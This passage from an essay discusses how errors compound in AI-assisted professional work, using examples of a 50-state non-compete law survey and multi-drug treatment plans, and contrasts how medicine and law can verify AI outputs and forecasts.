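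Production depends on whether the parts form a good whole. A survey of non-compete law in 50 states might have entries that are each right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 61%. The survey is still useful to lawyers, because a client usually needs one or two states and her lawyer can check those entries before relying on them. But a patient has to take a whole treatment plan at once. If it contains 12 drugs, a pharmacist can look up all 66 pairs, but nobody has studied most of the 220 combinations of three. An AI-built plan that draws on five specialties may be better than any one doctor could produce, but each specialist's approval doesn't show that the combination is safe.

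The professions differ most clearly in recognition. The human body responds to a treatment whatever doctors think of it, so medicine has a test that experts can't overrule, though it takes months or years and puts patients at some risk. Law has no such test of which argument is right, but it does have one for forecasts. A model might predict rulings on clauses like the sales manager's better than any lawyer, and developers could confirm this against past and future rulings. The employer could settle based on such a forecast even if nobody understood it, but the court couldn't use it to decide the case, because the judge has to give reasons that other people can assess.
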